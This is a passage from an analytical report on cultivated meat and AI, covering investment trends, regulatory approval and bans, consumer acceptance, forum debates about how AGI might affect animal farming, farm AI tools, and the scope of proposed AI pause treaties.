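Investors put roughly $1 billion into cultivated meat in 2021 and $922 million in 2022. The total fell to $226 million in 2023, $139 million in 2024 and $74 million in 2025. GFI's newest report has the same figures for 2024 and 2025, although its web summary, *State of the Industry*, gives $144 million for 2024. Three companies (Aleph Farms, Mosa Meat and BlueNalu) raised more than three quarters of the 2025 total.

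Some fall in investment was likely, because low interest rates had made 2021 a record year for venture capital of every kind. But between 2022 and 2023, investment in cultivated meat fell by three quarters, while investment in food and farming start-ups roughly halved. Investors are still funding other alternative proteins. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Foodtech VC Trends Preview* reports that precision fermentation received more than half of the capital invested in the field in 2024 and 2025.

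AI may be making the funding shortage worse. AI companies took nearly half of the world's venture funding in 2025, and an industry analyst quoted by Rethink Priorities described a "VC flight out of everything not AI". But AI tools can also help a small company's money last longer by reducing experiments and paperwork, and a company that uses them well might appeal to investors who are looking for AI. Neither benefit is visible in the funding totals so far. A pause might free up some of the money now going into AI, but there is little reason to expect much of it to go to alternative proteins.

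### Getting permission to sell

At a conference in March 2026, a panel of company leaders had to choose between fast-track approval, a 100,000-litre bioreactor and a massive drop in the cost of growth medium. Most chose approval, because it brings revenue, customer feedback and investor confidence. By April, seven companies had clearance to sell cultivated meat, and people could legally buy it in Singapore, the United States and Australia.

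Approval takes years for several reasons. Food agencies are often short of staff, and applicants can't always tell in advance what evidence an agency will want. An analysis of 292 applications for new foods of all kinds in the European Union found that the food safety authority asked for more data an average of 2.7 times per application, and that waiting for the answers took up 47% of the evaluation time. Applicants also have to describe how they will make the product at commercial scale, which requires data from a large vessel. They may not be able to pay for that vessel until approval lets them sell the product.

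Approvals also tend to cover one product made in one way, so a company that changes its cell line, medium or process may have to apply again. This reduces the value of the AI tools that work best. A laboratory might use Bayesian optimisation to find a better medium every few months, but the company could have to wait for a new review before selling meat grown in each one.

Rethink Priorities guesses, with low to medium confidence, that AI could take 6 to 12 months off a two-and-a-half-year approval process. This assumes that AI halves both the time companies spend preparing applications and the time agency scientists spend evaluating them, which is probably optimistic. For that to save 6 to 12 months, the two tasks must currently take 12 to 24 of the 30 months, so 6 to 18 months would remain even if AI did both instantly. Some of that remaining time is bureaucratic and political delay. Bruce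 Friedrich, who founded the Good Food Institute and is probably the best-known optimist about cultivated meat, complains in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* (2026) that approvals have dragged on for years after agencies finished their reviews.

Regulatory agencies have begun to use AI themselves. In December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration gave all its employees access to AI agents for work that includes safety reviews. The agency mainly reviews drugs and medical devices, and it is unclear whether AI will speed up its reviews of new foods.

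### Bans in the United States and Europe

Even an approved product may be illegal in some places. In spring 2026, Rethink Priorities counted eight US states that banned sales. The bans in Alabama, Florida, Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska are permanent. Indiana's lasts until June 2027, Texas's until September 2027 and South Dakota's until June 2031. All except Texas also ban production. About 75 million people, or 21.5% of the US population, live in the eight states. The count may have risen since, because legislators in Georgia, Oklahoma, West Virginia and Wyoming had also proposed bans in 2026.

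Other news from 2026 was mixed. A proposed ban failed in Arizona for the second time, though Giddens (2026), in *Hobbs signs 'Groseta Act'*, reports that the governor signed a law in June requiring labels on meat from cultivated cells. In Florida, the producer Upside Foods sued to overturn the ban and lost. Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026) says that a federal appeals court found no conflict between the ban and federal inspection law, and expects the decision to encourage other states. (It carried the news in October, but an appeals court had already ruled for Florida in March, so these may be two rulings or late coverage of one.)

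Farmers are not united behind the bans. Scott-Reid (2025), in *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading*, found ranchers who oppose them.

As of September 2026, the European Union had approved no cultivated meat, so companies could not legally sell it there. Italy and Hungary have banned it in advance, although the bans may be unenforceable because the governments failed to notify the EU. A proposed ban in Romania is unresolved, and a French bill from 2023 did not progress.

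National governments could also stop an approval for the whole EU. A new food first needs a safety assessment from the European Food Safety Authority. If the product passes, the European Commission drafts an act to approve it, and a committee with a representative from every member state votes on the draft. Four or more countries that together have more than 35% of the EU's population can block it, and abstentions count as votes against.

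Opponents are close to having a blocking minority. In January 2024 Italy, France and Austria wrote a note to the other governments raising concerns about the safety of cultivated meat, and eleven more countries joined them. Italy, France and Austria together have about 30% of the EU's population. Hungary would add a fourth country and about 2%, and Romania another 4% or so, which would take the five just past the population threshold. A government that signed the note might still vote for a particular product with a good safety assessment, but it could also help block the product by abstaining.

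AI offers little help against bans on cultivated meat. Advocates could use it to spot bills early or identify legislators who might change their minds, but so could the meat industry. A better product might not weaken the opposition either. Many legislators want to protect farmers, and cheap cultivated chicken would threaten farmers more than today's expensive quail does. Other politicians object on cultural grounds, like Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who presented his state's ban as resistance to a "global elite". But banning a cheap and popular food would annoy more voters and cost a state more investment than banning one that hardly anyone can buy.

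### What buyers say and what they do

Answers to surveys depend heavily on the question and on where researchers ask it. GFI collected these from 2025:

| Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four large Chinese cities | Would you try it? | 77% yes |
| United States | Would you try a free sample? | 30% very or extremely likely, 29% somewhat likely |
| Six European countries | Would you try it? | 35% yes |
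| United States | Would you buy it? | 19% likely, 25% somewhat likely |
| Australia | Would you eat it regularly at home? | 26% yes |

Fewer people say they would eat cultivated meat regularly than say they would taste it, and only regular eating would reduce the number of farmed animals. Even people's answers about what they would buy may overstate sales. In a study by Brachem and colleagues, 59% of the meals people chose hypothetically were meat-free, compared with 36% of the meals actually sold. The study didn't include cultivated meat, but if the same proportion applied to the 19% of Americans who say they would buy it, about 12% would actually do so.

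People also refuse for many different reasons. In a 2024 survey of Americans who were unlikely to try cultivated meat, 37% preferred conventional meat, 36% did not consider cultivated meat natural, 26% wanted to help farmers and 25% expected to dislike the taste or texture. Better research could address the concerns about taste and texture, and perhaps part of the preference for conventional meat. A recent meta-analysis found that food technology neophobia, an aversion to foods because of the technology used to make them, strongly predicts rejection of cultivated meat. This differs from a dislike of unfamiliar food, which repeated tasting may reduce.

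Worries about ultra-processed food could hurt sales of plant-based products, though Green Queen's *Global Sales of Plant-Based Food Grew by 3% in 2025* reports slow growth despite heightened concern about processing. Safety is a related problem for cultivated meat. FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat's trust and safety challenge* (2026) notes that no study has shown harm from cultivated meat but that long-term evidence is limited, and suggests that trust may be a bigger barrier than science. AI can't do much to speed up the collection of long-term evidence, because people have to eat the food for years.

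Taste tests help separate the food from its reputation. In a blind test, tasters don't know what they are eating, so they judge only the food. In a deceptive test, researchers serve everyone ordinary meat but tell some people it is something else, so any difference in their ratings comes from the label. Deceptive tests are useful for cultivated meat because they show how people might react to a perfect copy, which nobody can make yet. Blind tests of actual cultivated meat are harder to arrange, partly because of restrictions on tasting before approval.

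Taste tests that present ordinary meat as cultivated have produced conflicting results. Rolland and colleagues found in 2020 that people preferred the taste of an ordinary burger when they believed it was cultivated. However, the researchers had served the "cultivated" burger in smaller pieces, which may have made it seem scarce and special. At the National University of Singapore, researchers served ordinary chicken nuggets labelled as conventional, plant-based or cultivated, and tasters accepted the "cultivated" nuggets less than the other two. When the researchers explained the benefits of cultivated meat, acceptance rose to about the level of conventional meat. Rolland's tasters had also received information about cultivated meat, which could be why they responded so favourably.

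Shoppers spend little time reading a supermarket label, and in the EU companies will have fewer words to choose from when writing one. In 2026 the EU barred plant-based and cultivated products from using names such as "chicken" and "beef", though "burger" and "nuggets" remain legal. Companies can use AI to test messages on different groups of shoppers, but it is unclear whether better messages change an aversion to food technology.

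The few people who have eaten cultivated meat mostly liked it, but they are an unusual group. A hundred customers in Singapore who had bought cultivated chicken rated their willingness to eat it again at 4.41 out of 5. They had all registered in advance to get it, and the researchers did not find out whether they would give up ordinary chicken.

### Whether matching meat would replace it

Much of the strategy behind alternative proteins assumes that people will switch once a substitute matches meat on price, taste and convenience, a condition often called parity. Jacob Peacock disputes this in a review published in *Appetite* in January 2026, arguing that plant-based products with competitive prices, taste and convenience would not currently replace most meat consumption. Rethink Priorities makes a similar point about cultivated meat, noting that culture, social norms, aversion to new foods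 and ideas about naturalness also affect what people eat. At exact parity, a shopper who is happy with chicken also has no particular reason to change.

Suppose, for illustration, that out of every hundred shoppers, 25 would buy cultivated chicken at the same price as ordinary chicken, 35 would buy it only if it were at least 30% cheaper, and 40 would not buy it at any price. Then at most 25 would switch at equal prices, compared with 60 at a 30% discount.

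So one reply to Peacock is that companies need not stop at parity. Several studies have found large groups of consumers who would want a discount to choose cultivated meat, so a low enough price might win some of them over. If AI can make it much cheaper than chicken, his conclusion about parity matters less. But the 40 who refuse at any price would remain, and AI might also make chicken cheaper.

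Another reply is that his review covers plant-based products, while cultivated meat is meat. It might reach people who will never accept soy. The evidence for this is thin. One study found that largely the same people were interested in both. In another, only 9% of respondents rejected plant-based meat but said they would buy cultivated meat, and a further 9% said they might. A more hopeful sign comes from a survey of Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, where 43% of people with no intention of eating less meat said they would try the cultivated kind. (Trying it is, again, a low bar.)

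Peacock's conclusion also leaves room for large changes. He describes only what is "currently" true, so consumers could still get used to the products, though the limited evidence suggests that this happens slowly. Replacing less than half of all meat could still spare an enormous number of animals. The one-third displacement in the worked example near the start would be consistent with everything he claims.

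Friedrich is optimistic about an earlier stage, matching the price of conventional meat. He writes that if cultivated meat never does so, it will be because "we failed at execution", not because of the science. He points out that people also dismissed aeroplanes and internet commerce before they succeeded, but the fall in costs is better evidence. He quotes Zak Weston of Food System Innovations, who reviewed cost analyses from five companies and concluded that the companies could match or undercut the price of animal meat with their present cells and media if they had commercial-scale factories. These projections are for factories that don't exist and rely on the companies' own analyses, and Believer's experience is a reason for caution.

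Friedrich and Peacock could both be right, since cultivated meat could reach parity with conventional meat and still fail to replace most of it. Friedrich concedes that state bans, slow approvals and a lack of money for factories are problems. If he is right that the science already looks good, the research that AI speeds up most is not what is holding the industry back, so his optimism doesn't make AI look more important.

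### Why faster research moves the delay elsewhere

At any given time, one stage usually limits how much cultivated meat people can eat. Let K be the share of the world's meat that the factories could supply, L the share of the market where sale is legal, and b the share of purchases there that buyers would switch. Then

sales = the smaller of K and L × b

Suppose K is 0.3%, L is 80% and b is 25%. Buyers would take 20% of the market, but the factories can supply only 0.3%, so sales are 0.3%. Doubling the number of factories would double sales, but persuading more people to buy the product would have no effect. Once the factories can supply 20%, any additional factories would stand idle until legislators repealed some bans or more people wanted the product. Displacement would always be lower than sales, because some buyers would otherwise have eaten beans rather than meat.

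Speeding up one stage can also slow down the next. An agency that can finish four reviews a year and receives four applications a year keeps up. If AI helps companies submit six a year, the backlog grows by two a year, and after six years a new applicant waits three years for its review to start. The agency could use AI to review faster, but only where it is willing to let AI replace the judgement of its staff.

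The same thing happens to the total time. Suppose research takes twenty years without AI and nine with it, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that approval takes another two and a half years, and building factories and winning over buyers takes fifteen. These figures are invented. If each stage has to wait for the one before, AI cuts the total from 37.5 years to 26.5. Research goes 2.2 times faster, but the whole process goes only 1.4 times faster.

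In practice the stages overlap. Companies can sell an imperfect product, learn to run a factory and let buyers get used to the idea while research continues. This overlap affects how much a pause in AI would delay the final result. If factories, approvals and public acceptance need fifteen more years whatever happens, and research needs only nine, a three-year delay to research need not delay the final result. If investors and regulators wait for a better product before acting, the same research delay pushes the final result back by the full three years.

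The industry is closer to the second case. GFI found only three companies (Wildtype, Good Meat and Vow) with sustained sales in 2025, so most shoppers have had no chance to get used to cultivated meat. Funders could change that without more advanced AI by fighting bans, helping agencies hire reviewers and paying for shared pilot plants. The more of this they did during a pause, the less the pause would delay cultivated meat.

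## Whether more general AI would end animal farming or make it cheaper

The AI tools described so far help people do their jobs, but AGI could do the jobs itself, including those of the food regulator, the meat lobbyist and the manager of a chicken barn. Today's obstacles may therefore be a poor guide to a world with AGI. In March 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, spent a week debating the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) collects the posts, and the argument continued into the summer. The writers who discussed factory farming mostly accepted that AGI could work out how to make good cultivated meat. They disagreed about whether today's governments and tastes would still matter by then, and about how much the same AI would help chicken farmers.

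### Whether the obstacles would survive AGI

A post by Hannah McKay, included in the forum's weekly *Best of* selection, discusses what else would have to happen for AGI to "solve" cultivated meat. She considers AI that works at the level of a competent to expert human, not superintelligence. In her view, someone would have to direct this AI at cultivated meat, and it would have to finish the science and make large-scale production affordable. Regulators would have to speed up, legislators would have to lift their bans, and people would have to choose the product. All of this would have to happen soon enough to matter for animals.

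McKay is optimistic about the science, because AGI could run its own experiments to get around the shortage of data. She is less sure about regulators. Britain's Food Standards Agency has hired an AI company, Aiimi, for two years to help its staff process applications for new products, which suggests some willingness to use the technology. But the law may still require a human to make the final decision, and an agency would face consequences if its AI cleared a harmful food. She sees no obvious way for AGI to reverse the bans. Both sides could use AGI to write advertising, and the meat industry has more money to spend on it.

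AGI could also weaken the political case for cultivated meat. One reader of McKay's post pointed out that if AGI quickly replaced fossil fuels, governments would have less need to cut livestock emissions, which is one of their main reasons for supporting alternatives.

To show how quickly the odds can shrink, McKay put example numbers on the science, manufacturing, regulation, politics and consumers, in that order:

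0.95 × 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 0.11

She says the resulting 11% is not a prediction. Multiplying the chances is valid only if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. Without that assumption, the same five numbers are compatible with any overall chance from 0 to 40%. The chance would be 40% if everything else improved whenever politics did, and zero if regulators sped up only when politicians stayed hostile.

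McKay expects some links of each kind and doubts that allowing for them would make the total high. But AGI acts on all five steps at once, which is a good reason to think the links are mostly positive. An AI that can replace a food agency's reviewers can probably also run a factory and change some voters' minds. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI changes society so much that all five obstacles disappear, and that McKay's 11% holds otherwise. The total is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.11, or about 38%, so the chance of such a change matters more than any of the five original numbers.

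The chain is also too strict because it counts a partial failure as a complete one. A ban in Florida, for example, doesn't stop anyone in California from eating cultivated chicken. Legislators can also vote again. If the 40% for politics were the chance of success in each decade, the chance of at least one success in three decades would be 78%, though a later legislature could bring the bans back. The chain is too lenient because its five numbers leave out McKay's first condition, that somebody directs AGI at the problem. If AGI is cheap and widely available, advocates and small companies can do that themselves. If a few governments or companies control it, cultivated meat has to compete with cancer research and national security for its use. An 80% chance of getting enough attention would reduce the 11% to 9%.

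### Whether AGI would leave the institutions standing

Michael Dickens, who wrote for the debate week, thinks this kind of analysis assumes an implausible future, in which AI is transformative and factory farming persists. He considers only two futures plausible. In one, AI progress slows down, because it hits a natural limit or because people decide to stop it. In the other, superintelligence makes the future very strange, with digital minds and self-replicating spacecraft.

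Dickens borrows an analogy from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which someone lives in England from 1520 to 2020 but experiences time a hundred times more slowly than everyone else, so that five centuries feel like five years. To that person, railways appear one month and cover the country the next. People living alongside AIs that think a hundred times faster than they do might have a similar experience. He guesses that such AIs could develop self-replicating machines in roughly five years, and anyone who could build those could easily grow meat more cheaply than a farmer can.

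Dickens thinks McKay's assumptions would fail even if AI became no better than the best 1% of humans. If anyone could run unlimited cheap copies of such a worker, nearly everyone would lose their job, and he doubts that the farm lobby would keep its influence through that. In a reply to McKay, he argued that assuming politics will stay the same is itself a political forecast, so she couldn't avoid making one that way.

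McKay answered that institutions and tastes might persist "at least for a little while". People could insist that humans keep making the final decisions, and could want familiar food however rich they became. She accepts that most of her conclusions fail if superintelligence quickly follows AGI, so a lot of the disagreement is about how long that gap lasts. A gap of twenty years would leave time for lobbying, bans and slow changes in taste. Dickens expects the gap to be short unless people deliberately stop AI development.

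Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West argued in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (2025) that advocates whose plans suit a "normal(ish)" world are in effect betting that transformative AI will come late or change less than people expect. That bet can be reasonable if they make it knowingly.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, don't discuss meat, but they support McKay's side on the general question. They call advanced AI transformative, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than progress in capabilities does. They describe the opposing view, that superintelligence will obliterate such bottlenecks, as technological determinism, and say many AI chief executives hold it. Their views are the founding beliefs of STABL, a new research organisation that studies the bottlenecks.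 These beliefs are a thesis to investigate, and they don't settle whether the bottlenecks would remain if AI could do the work of the organisations themselves.

Religious law is one institution that more capable AI might not replace. In May 2025 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a leading authority on Islamic law, approved eating cultivated meat under certain conditions. Companies' present methods don't meet those conditions, and not every school of Islamic thought agrees with the ruling. Bella, whose post gave a more than 20% chance of a roadmap to competitive clean meat, notes that non-halal meat could be unavailable to as many as two billion people. AGI could probably design a process that meets the academy's conditions, but Muslims would still look to scholars they trust to judge whether it did.

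Matt Reardon reached a conclusion close to Dickens's in a short note. He argued that a civilisation able to settle space would have much better uses for matter and energy than terraforming planets for people who eat meat, and that it would keep factory farming only if it had "a pathological obsession with maintaining traditions". One commenter was around 99% confident that transformative AI will end factory farming. Another gave the example of a company that wants to mine Venus. It could send robots, which don't need food, or spend centuries making the planet habitable for human miners.

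As a counterexample, the same commenter noted that some American ports have to pay dock workers to do nothing because machines have taken over their jobs, and that a future law could similarly require human miners on Venus. Wealthy societies keep many inefficient customs because people like them. Reardon's argument is also mainly about space, and it applies less to Earth, where billions of people already eat meat and expect to continue. Some AI safety researchers in the discussion thought biological humans would mostly disappear or become marginal even if AI goes well. That would end most farming, but people who say AI will solve cultivated meat have a very different future in mind.

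Dickens is persuasive that nobody should project a 2026 ban far into a world with superintelligence. His stronger claim, that farming could not survive in such a world, doesn't follow from the strangeness alone. In the five centuries of Kokotajlo's analogy, people changed their religion, their work and their form of government, and at the end of them they were raising far more animals for food than at the beginning, in worse conditions. (Farming would also end if superintelligence killed everyone, which is what Dickens expects from a misaligned one.)

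### If both kinds of meat become cheap

A third view, set out in June 2026 by Hazo, a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum, is that AI will transform production without favouring cultivated meat. Hazo expects cultivated meat to become practical only once robots are building and running its factories cheaply and AI has given people much better control over biology. But robots can also build barns, and better control over biology also helps people who breed chickens. Both kinds of meat would then cost little more than the crops that go into them. If a year's supply of one costs a rich person $10 and the other $10.25, people will eat whichever they prefer.

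Hazo sees little evidence that people will prefer cultivated meat, given how strongly many of them care about food being natural. McKay notes that with high enough incomes, even a steak costing hundreds of dollars would be affordable. Assuming transformative AI arrives and humans survive, Hazo gives an 80% chance that someone develops cultivated meat. If someone does, Hazo gives a 40% chance that most meat eventually comes from it or from another method that doesn't involve living, feeling animals. The chance of both is therefore 32%.

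Hazo was answering *Intergalactic Torture Chambers* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger also guesses an 80% chance that cultivated meat will be developed, but gives it a 70% chance of displacing factory farming once it exists, for a combined chance of 56%. The blogger is more hopeful because people often come to trust a technology after it exists. For example, few people saw a use for computers before they had one. But the post cites a survey in which only about 13% of people in the United States and Britain said they would rather eat cultivated meat than ordinary meat.

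| Who | What the estimate covers | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| McKay (illustration only) | All five obstacles resolved under AGI | 11% |
| Bella | Roadmap to competitive clean meat within about 15 years | Over 20% |
| Hazo | Most meat comes from animal-free methods, given transformative AI | 32% |
| *Intergalactic Torture Chambers* | Cultivated meat replaces factory farming | 56% |
| *Intergalactic Torture Chambers* | Factory farming ends by any route | 60% |

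Each of these estimates is one person's guess, and they answer different questions. Only Bella's has a deadline. Bella bases it on how well the research suits AI. Animal cells divide about every 20 to 70 hours, which allows many rounds of experiments in a year, and separate teams of AIs could work on media, bioreactors and scaffolds in parallel. The estimate covers only the roadmap, and Bella expects building the factories and persuading people to take longer. Because the other estimates have no deadline, a person could accept the 56% and still think a pause in the next few years would make no difference to the outcome.

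The 32% and 56% estimates differ only because the two writers guess differently about displacement, and neither has much data. Rethink Priorities advises funders, whatever they think about AI, to measure acceptance and displacement as products reach the shops. Results from even a few cities would be more useful than further guesses.

Hazo's 32% is also less optimistic than it looks, because producing most meat without animals would not make factory farms obsolete. If world meat consumption doubled and animal-free methods supplied 51% of it, animal farms would still produce 98% as much meat as they do now.

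The 60% estimate implies that if cultivated meat fails to replace factory farming, which has a 44% chance of happening, something else would end it only about one time in eleven. That seems low, given that the writer credits moral campaigning, in the same post, with ending slavery in the British Empire while it was still profitable.

Consumer preferences could turn out better than Hazo expects. A commenter on McKay's post argued that if two packages look and taste the same, most shoppers will buy the cheaper one, and that an aversion to the technology will affect their choice only if the product is labeled. Governments that dislike cultivated meat will probably require the label. AI might also make cultivated meat better than the original. Bollard's *What could AI mean for animals?* suggests that AI could combine cells into tastier and more nutritious foods than evolution has produced. Hazo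 agrees that this is the most promising route, and advises developers to worry less about cost, which robots may bring down, and more about giving people a reason to want the product.

Meat producers might also switch to cultivated meat before their customers ask them to. Growing meat in vessels would spare them bird flu, slaughterhouses and the wait for animals to mature, and a company could patent the process. Another commenter on McKay's post says Friedrich thinks large meat companies will probably support cultivated meat for reasons like these, even if farmers oppose it. Hazo gives the health advantages less weight, since AI advanced enough to make cultivated meat cheap could probably control disease and contamination on farms as well.

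In an earlier post, Hazo considered whether today's meat companies would survive. Farming depends less on thinking than almost any other industry, so a great increase in machine intelligence alone might not change it much. A boom in robot factories would change it more, and new companies designed around robots could overtake ones like Tyson Foods, which have billions of dollars invested in older methods. This may be the only period when anyone could displace the big meat producers. But the new companies might just as easily run robotic chicken farms as grow chicken from cells.

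### Why shrimp may be harder to replace than beef

Animals spend much of their feed on things nobody eats, such as growing bones, keeping warm and moving around. That is the main theoretical reason to expect that cultivated meat could eventually undercut them. Farmers measure the loss with the feed conversion ratio, the number of kilograms of feed an animal needs to gain a kilogram of weight. Feed cost per kilogram of live animal is then

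feed cost = feed conversion ratio × price of feed

Hazo notes that shrimp need less than 2 kilograms of feed per kilogram of weight gained. If shrimp need 1.8 kilograms and a feedlot steer needs 7, and both eat feed costing $0.40 a kilogram (an unrealistic assumption), the feed costs $0.72 for a kilogram of shrimp and $2.80 for a kilogram of steer. Eliminating the feed bill could save no more than that, and cultivated cells need feeding too, usually with refined sugars and amino acids that cost more than grain. So Hazo thinks cultivated beef, especially the expensive cuts, could become cheaper than conventional beef, but cultivated shrimp might never become cheaper than conventional shrimp.

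The ratio makes shrimp look more efficient than they are, though, because it compares nearly dry feed with an animal that is about three quarters water. A kilogram of shrimp contains perhaps 250 grams of dry matter, made from about 1.6 kilograms of dry matter in the feed, so around 85% of the feed's dry matter doesn't end up in the shrimp. Some of the 250 grams is shell. Cultivated shrimp could therefore, in principle, be considerably more efficient. The economic argument is still reasonable, because low feed costs let shrimp farmers charge a low price that cultivated shrimp would have to beat.

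One steer yields a couple of hundred kilograms of meat, while one shrimp yields a few grams. If cultivated meat replaces beef first and struggles to compete with small, efficient animals, it will therefore spare far fewer animals than its share of the meat market suggests. The number of farmed animals could even rise if AI persuades farmers to switch from cattle to smaller animals. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* (2025), by Max Taylor, warns that an AGI that treated animal protein as the best kind might replace cows with more "efficient" animals such as fish.

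### What AI does for conventional farms

Farmers already use AI for some of the same purposes as cultivated meat companies. A typical monitoring system uses cameras or microphones in a barn and a model trained to recognise signs of trouble. Bollard described several such systems a few years ago. AudioT detects distress calls from chickens and warns the farmer about disease or crushing. Smartguard detects when a sow is about to lie on her piglets and prompts her to move. AI4Animals monitors animal welfare in Dutch slaughterhouses. Ranchers can also use AI to find grazing animals, according to Plant Based News' *AI Caught In ‘Tug-Of-War’ Between Animal Agriculture And Advocacy*.

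Other tools are designed to raise output. Microsoft helped a shrimp producer get 50% more from each acre, which Bollard presumes meant crowding the animals more closely. An IBM system called Pig Scale calculates the best weight at which to slaughter pigs. Digital phenotyping uses cameras and sensors to measure the traits of large numbers of birds. This lets breeders select the fastest-growing ones sooner, though chickens already grow faster than their bodies can comfortably support.

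AI also makes it easier to run very large farms and to farm new species. China has 26-storey pig farms that rely on AI to help manage them. Companies raise black soldier flies in automated containers, and some farmers feed the insects to chickens in place of soy. Raising each of those chickens means farming a great many insects. Funders who work on AI and animals have asked for studies of whether AI could make large-scale farming of octopuses and other cephalopods practical.

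Governments may pay for some of the equipment. In April 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a farm bill that would raise the government's maximum share of the cost of precision agriculture technology from 75% to 90% when farmers adopt it for conservation. The definition of this technology could include equipment in livestock barns, while no similar subsidy is available for bioreactors.

All this makes the third premise of the argument against a pause, that AI helps the alternatives more than it helps conventional farming, harder to satisfy than it first appears. Suppose AI cuts the cost of cultivated chicken from $12 a kilogram to $4, and the cost of ordinary chicken from $3 to $2. The cost of cultivated chicken has fallen much more, both in dollars and as a percentage. But it is still twice the cost of ordinary chicken, so few people switch, while everyone else buys more ordinary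 chicken because it's cheaper, and the number of chickens farmed goes up. For AI to reduce animal farming through price, alternatives have to become cheap enough to win customers over, and the meat those customers stop eating has to outweigh the extra meat that other people eat.

Bollard sees a limit on how efficient an animal can get, which should favour the alternatives in the long run, once both industries have used up the easy improvements. That limit is much less reassuring about the first ten or twenty years, when conventional producers can install a proven system in barns they already own while the cultivated meat industry is still trying to build its first large factories.

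### Whether farm AI helps the animals

Even if AI doesn't reduce the number of farmed animals, it might improve their lives. A chicken suffers less if a microphone detects its illness on the first day than if a worker notices it on the fourth. Lower mortality also means farmers need fewer animals for the same amount of meat. In a barn that starts with 20,000 chicks and loses 5%, 19,000 survive to slaughter. If monitoring cut the losses to 3%, the farmer could get the same 19,000 from about 19,600 chicks.

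The farmer could instead use the improvement to keep more birds. Disease is one limit on how many fit in a barn, so better detection could make it safe to start with 22,000. Antibiotics allowed farmers to crowd animals further in the same way, by keeping more of them alive in conditions that would otherwise have killed them. Critics of precision livestock farming, the use of such systems, add that the technology changes too fast for regulators to keep up and that outsiders can't inspect how a model makes its decisions.

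Bollard's evidence on adoption supports the same conclusion. Meat companies quickly took up antibiotics and mechanised slaughter, which made them money. They have mostly avoided immunocastration, an injection that replaces surgical castration, and in ovo sexing, which identifies males in the egg so that hatcheries don't kill them as chicks. He asks whether an industry that won't pay for air conditioning or fire sprinklers will pay for sensors to keep animals comfortable. Given this record, companies will probably adopt tools that detect expensive problems and ignore those that detect boredom or frustration.

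None of this directly compares how animals fare on farms with and without AI. Bollard's list is based largely on what the products are for, and his history covers older technologies. Some advocates think the outcome is still open and want to help companies with welfare-friendly systems reach the market first. Others want to keep AI out of factory farms. Open Paws, an organisation that builds AI for animal advocates, is trying to make it hard for farms to use AI. The documentary in Plant Based News' *AI And Animals* warns that there is limited time to prevent a "factory farming 2.0".

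### Whether wealth would pay for humane farms

Hazo's June post is mostly gloomy but ends with a more hopeful possibility. Farmers treat animals badly because treating them well costs money, and in a much richer world that cost would hardly matter. People could keep eating animals and pay for them to live well, through stricter laws or certification that uses AI to check every barn. This would not require anyone to like cultivated meat or adopt a new morality, since many people already say they care how farmers treat animals.

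Erich Grunewald made a similar argument in the debate week's discussion thread, *AGI & Animals*. He thinks attitudes to animals have improved over the centuries, and that people treat pets and working animals better than they used to. But he thinks technology outweighed that improvement by making animal products so cheap to produce, in ways that harm the animals. He expects technology to eventually make it cheap to act on kinder values too.

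But many improvements are already cheap. If better conditions added $0.50 to the cost of a kilogram of chicken, someone who eats 30 kilograms a year would pay $15 more, which most people in rich countries could afford today. Bollard observes that the world has had enough wealth to end factory farming many times over and has chosen not to. Hazo concedes that farms neglect improvements that would cost almost nothing, and isn't sure whether competition would still drive standards down if better ones cost close to zero. A producer who spends more can still lose customers to one who doesn't, so extra money probably helps only where a law or a large buyer sets the same standard for everyone.

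Wealth from AGI could harm animals before it helps them. People in poorer countries usually eat more meat as they earn more, and McKay worries that AGI could raise incomes before alternatives are widely available and familiar. Producers would meet the demand with the systems they know how to build. By the time cultivated meat was ready to compete, the new barns' owners, workers and suppliers would have a reason to defend them.

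## Which AI systems a pause would stop

The case against a pause also assumes that a pause would stop the AI that alternative protein research needs. "Pause" can mean anything from a few weeks' delay at one company to a worldwide ban lasting decades, so whether the assumption holds depends on the proposal. None of the main proposals would stop a laboratory from using AI to choose its next culture medium. The strictest would stop anyone from training another protein model as large as today's biggest without permission from an international body. Pause advocates mainly want to stop more capable general models, including ones that might run whole research projects on their own.

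### What the proposals would forbid

PauseAI's 2024 proposal would forbid training any general AI system that has more than a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or is likely to be more capable than GPT-4. PauseAI accepts that developers may never be able to guarantee safety, in which case the ban would be permanent. The ban would not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. But PauseAI also wants an international agency to approve all training runs above a certain size, for example a billion parameters, and doesn't repeat the exception for narrow systems there. Several biology models have more than a billion parameters, so their developers might need approval.

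GPT-4 is now far behind the frontier, and the proposal has no provision for the stronger models that companies have released since. By February 2025, PauseAI had changed its main demand to a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems".

The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets no numerical threshold. The Future of Life Institute describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Taken literally, the *Statement*'s ban would let companies train models as good as the best human scientists. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a government enforcing the ban would have to stop companies before they reached superintelligence. The amount of useful science the ban prevented would depend on how early the government stopped them.

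A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, leaves a very wide margin. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
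- Any training run above 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer must give the treaty's technical body access to all the code and data, and may use only training methods from an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no approval.

These limits apply to narrow scientific models as well as general ones. The technical body could make exceptions, even above 10²⁴, for activities it considers safe, and the listed examples include medical technology and self-driving vehicles but not food. Either the United States or China could veto an exception. A separate article permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and robots for particular tasks, but restricts research that would make general models more capable or AI chips more efficient.

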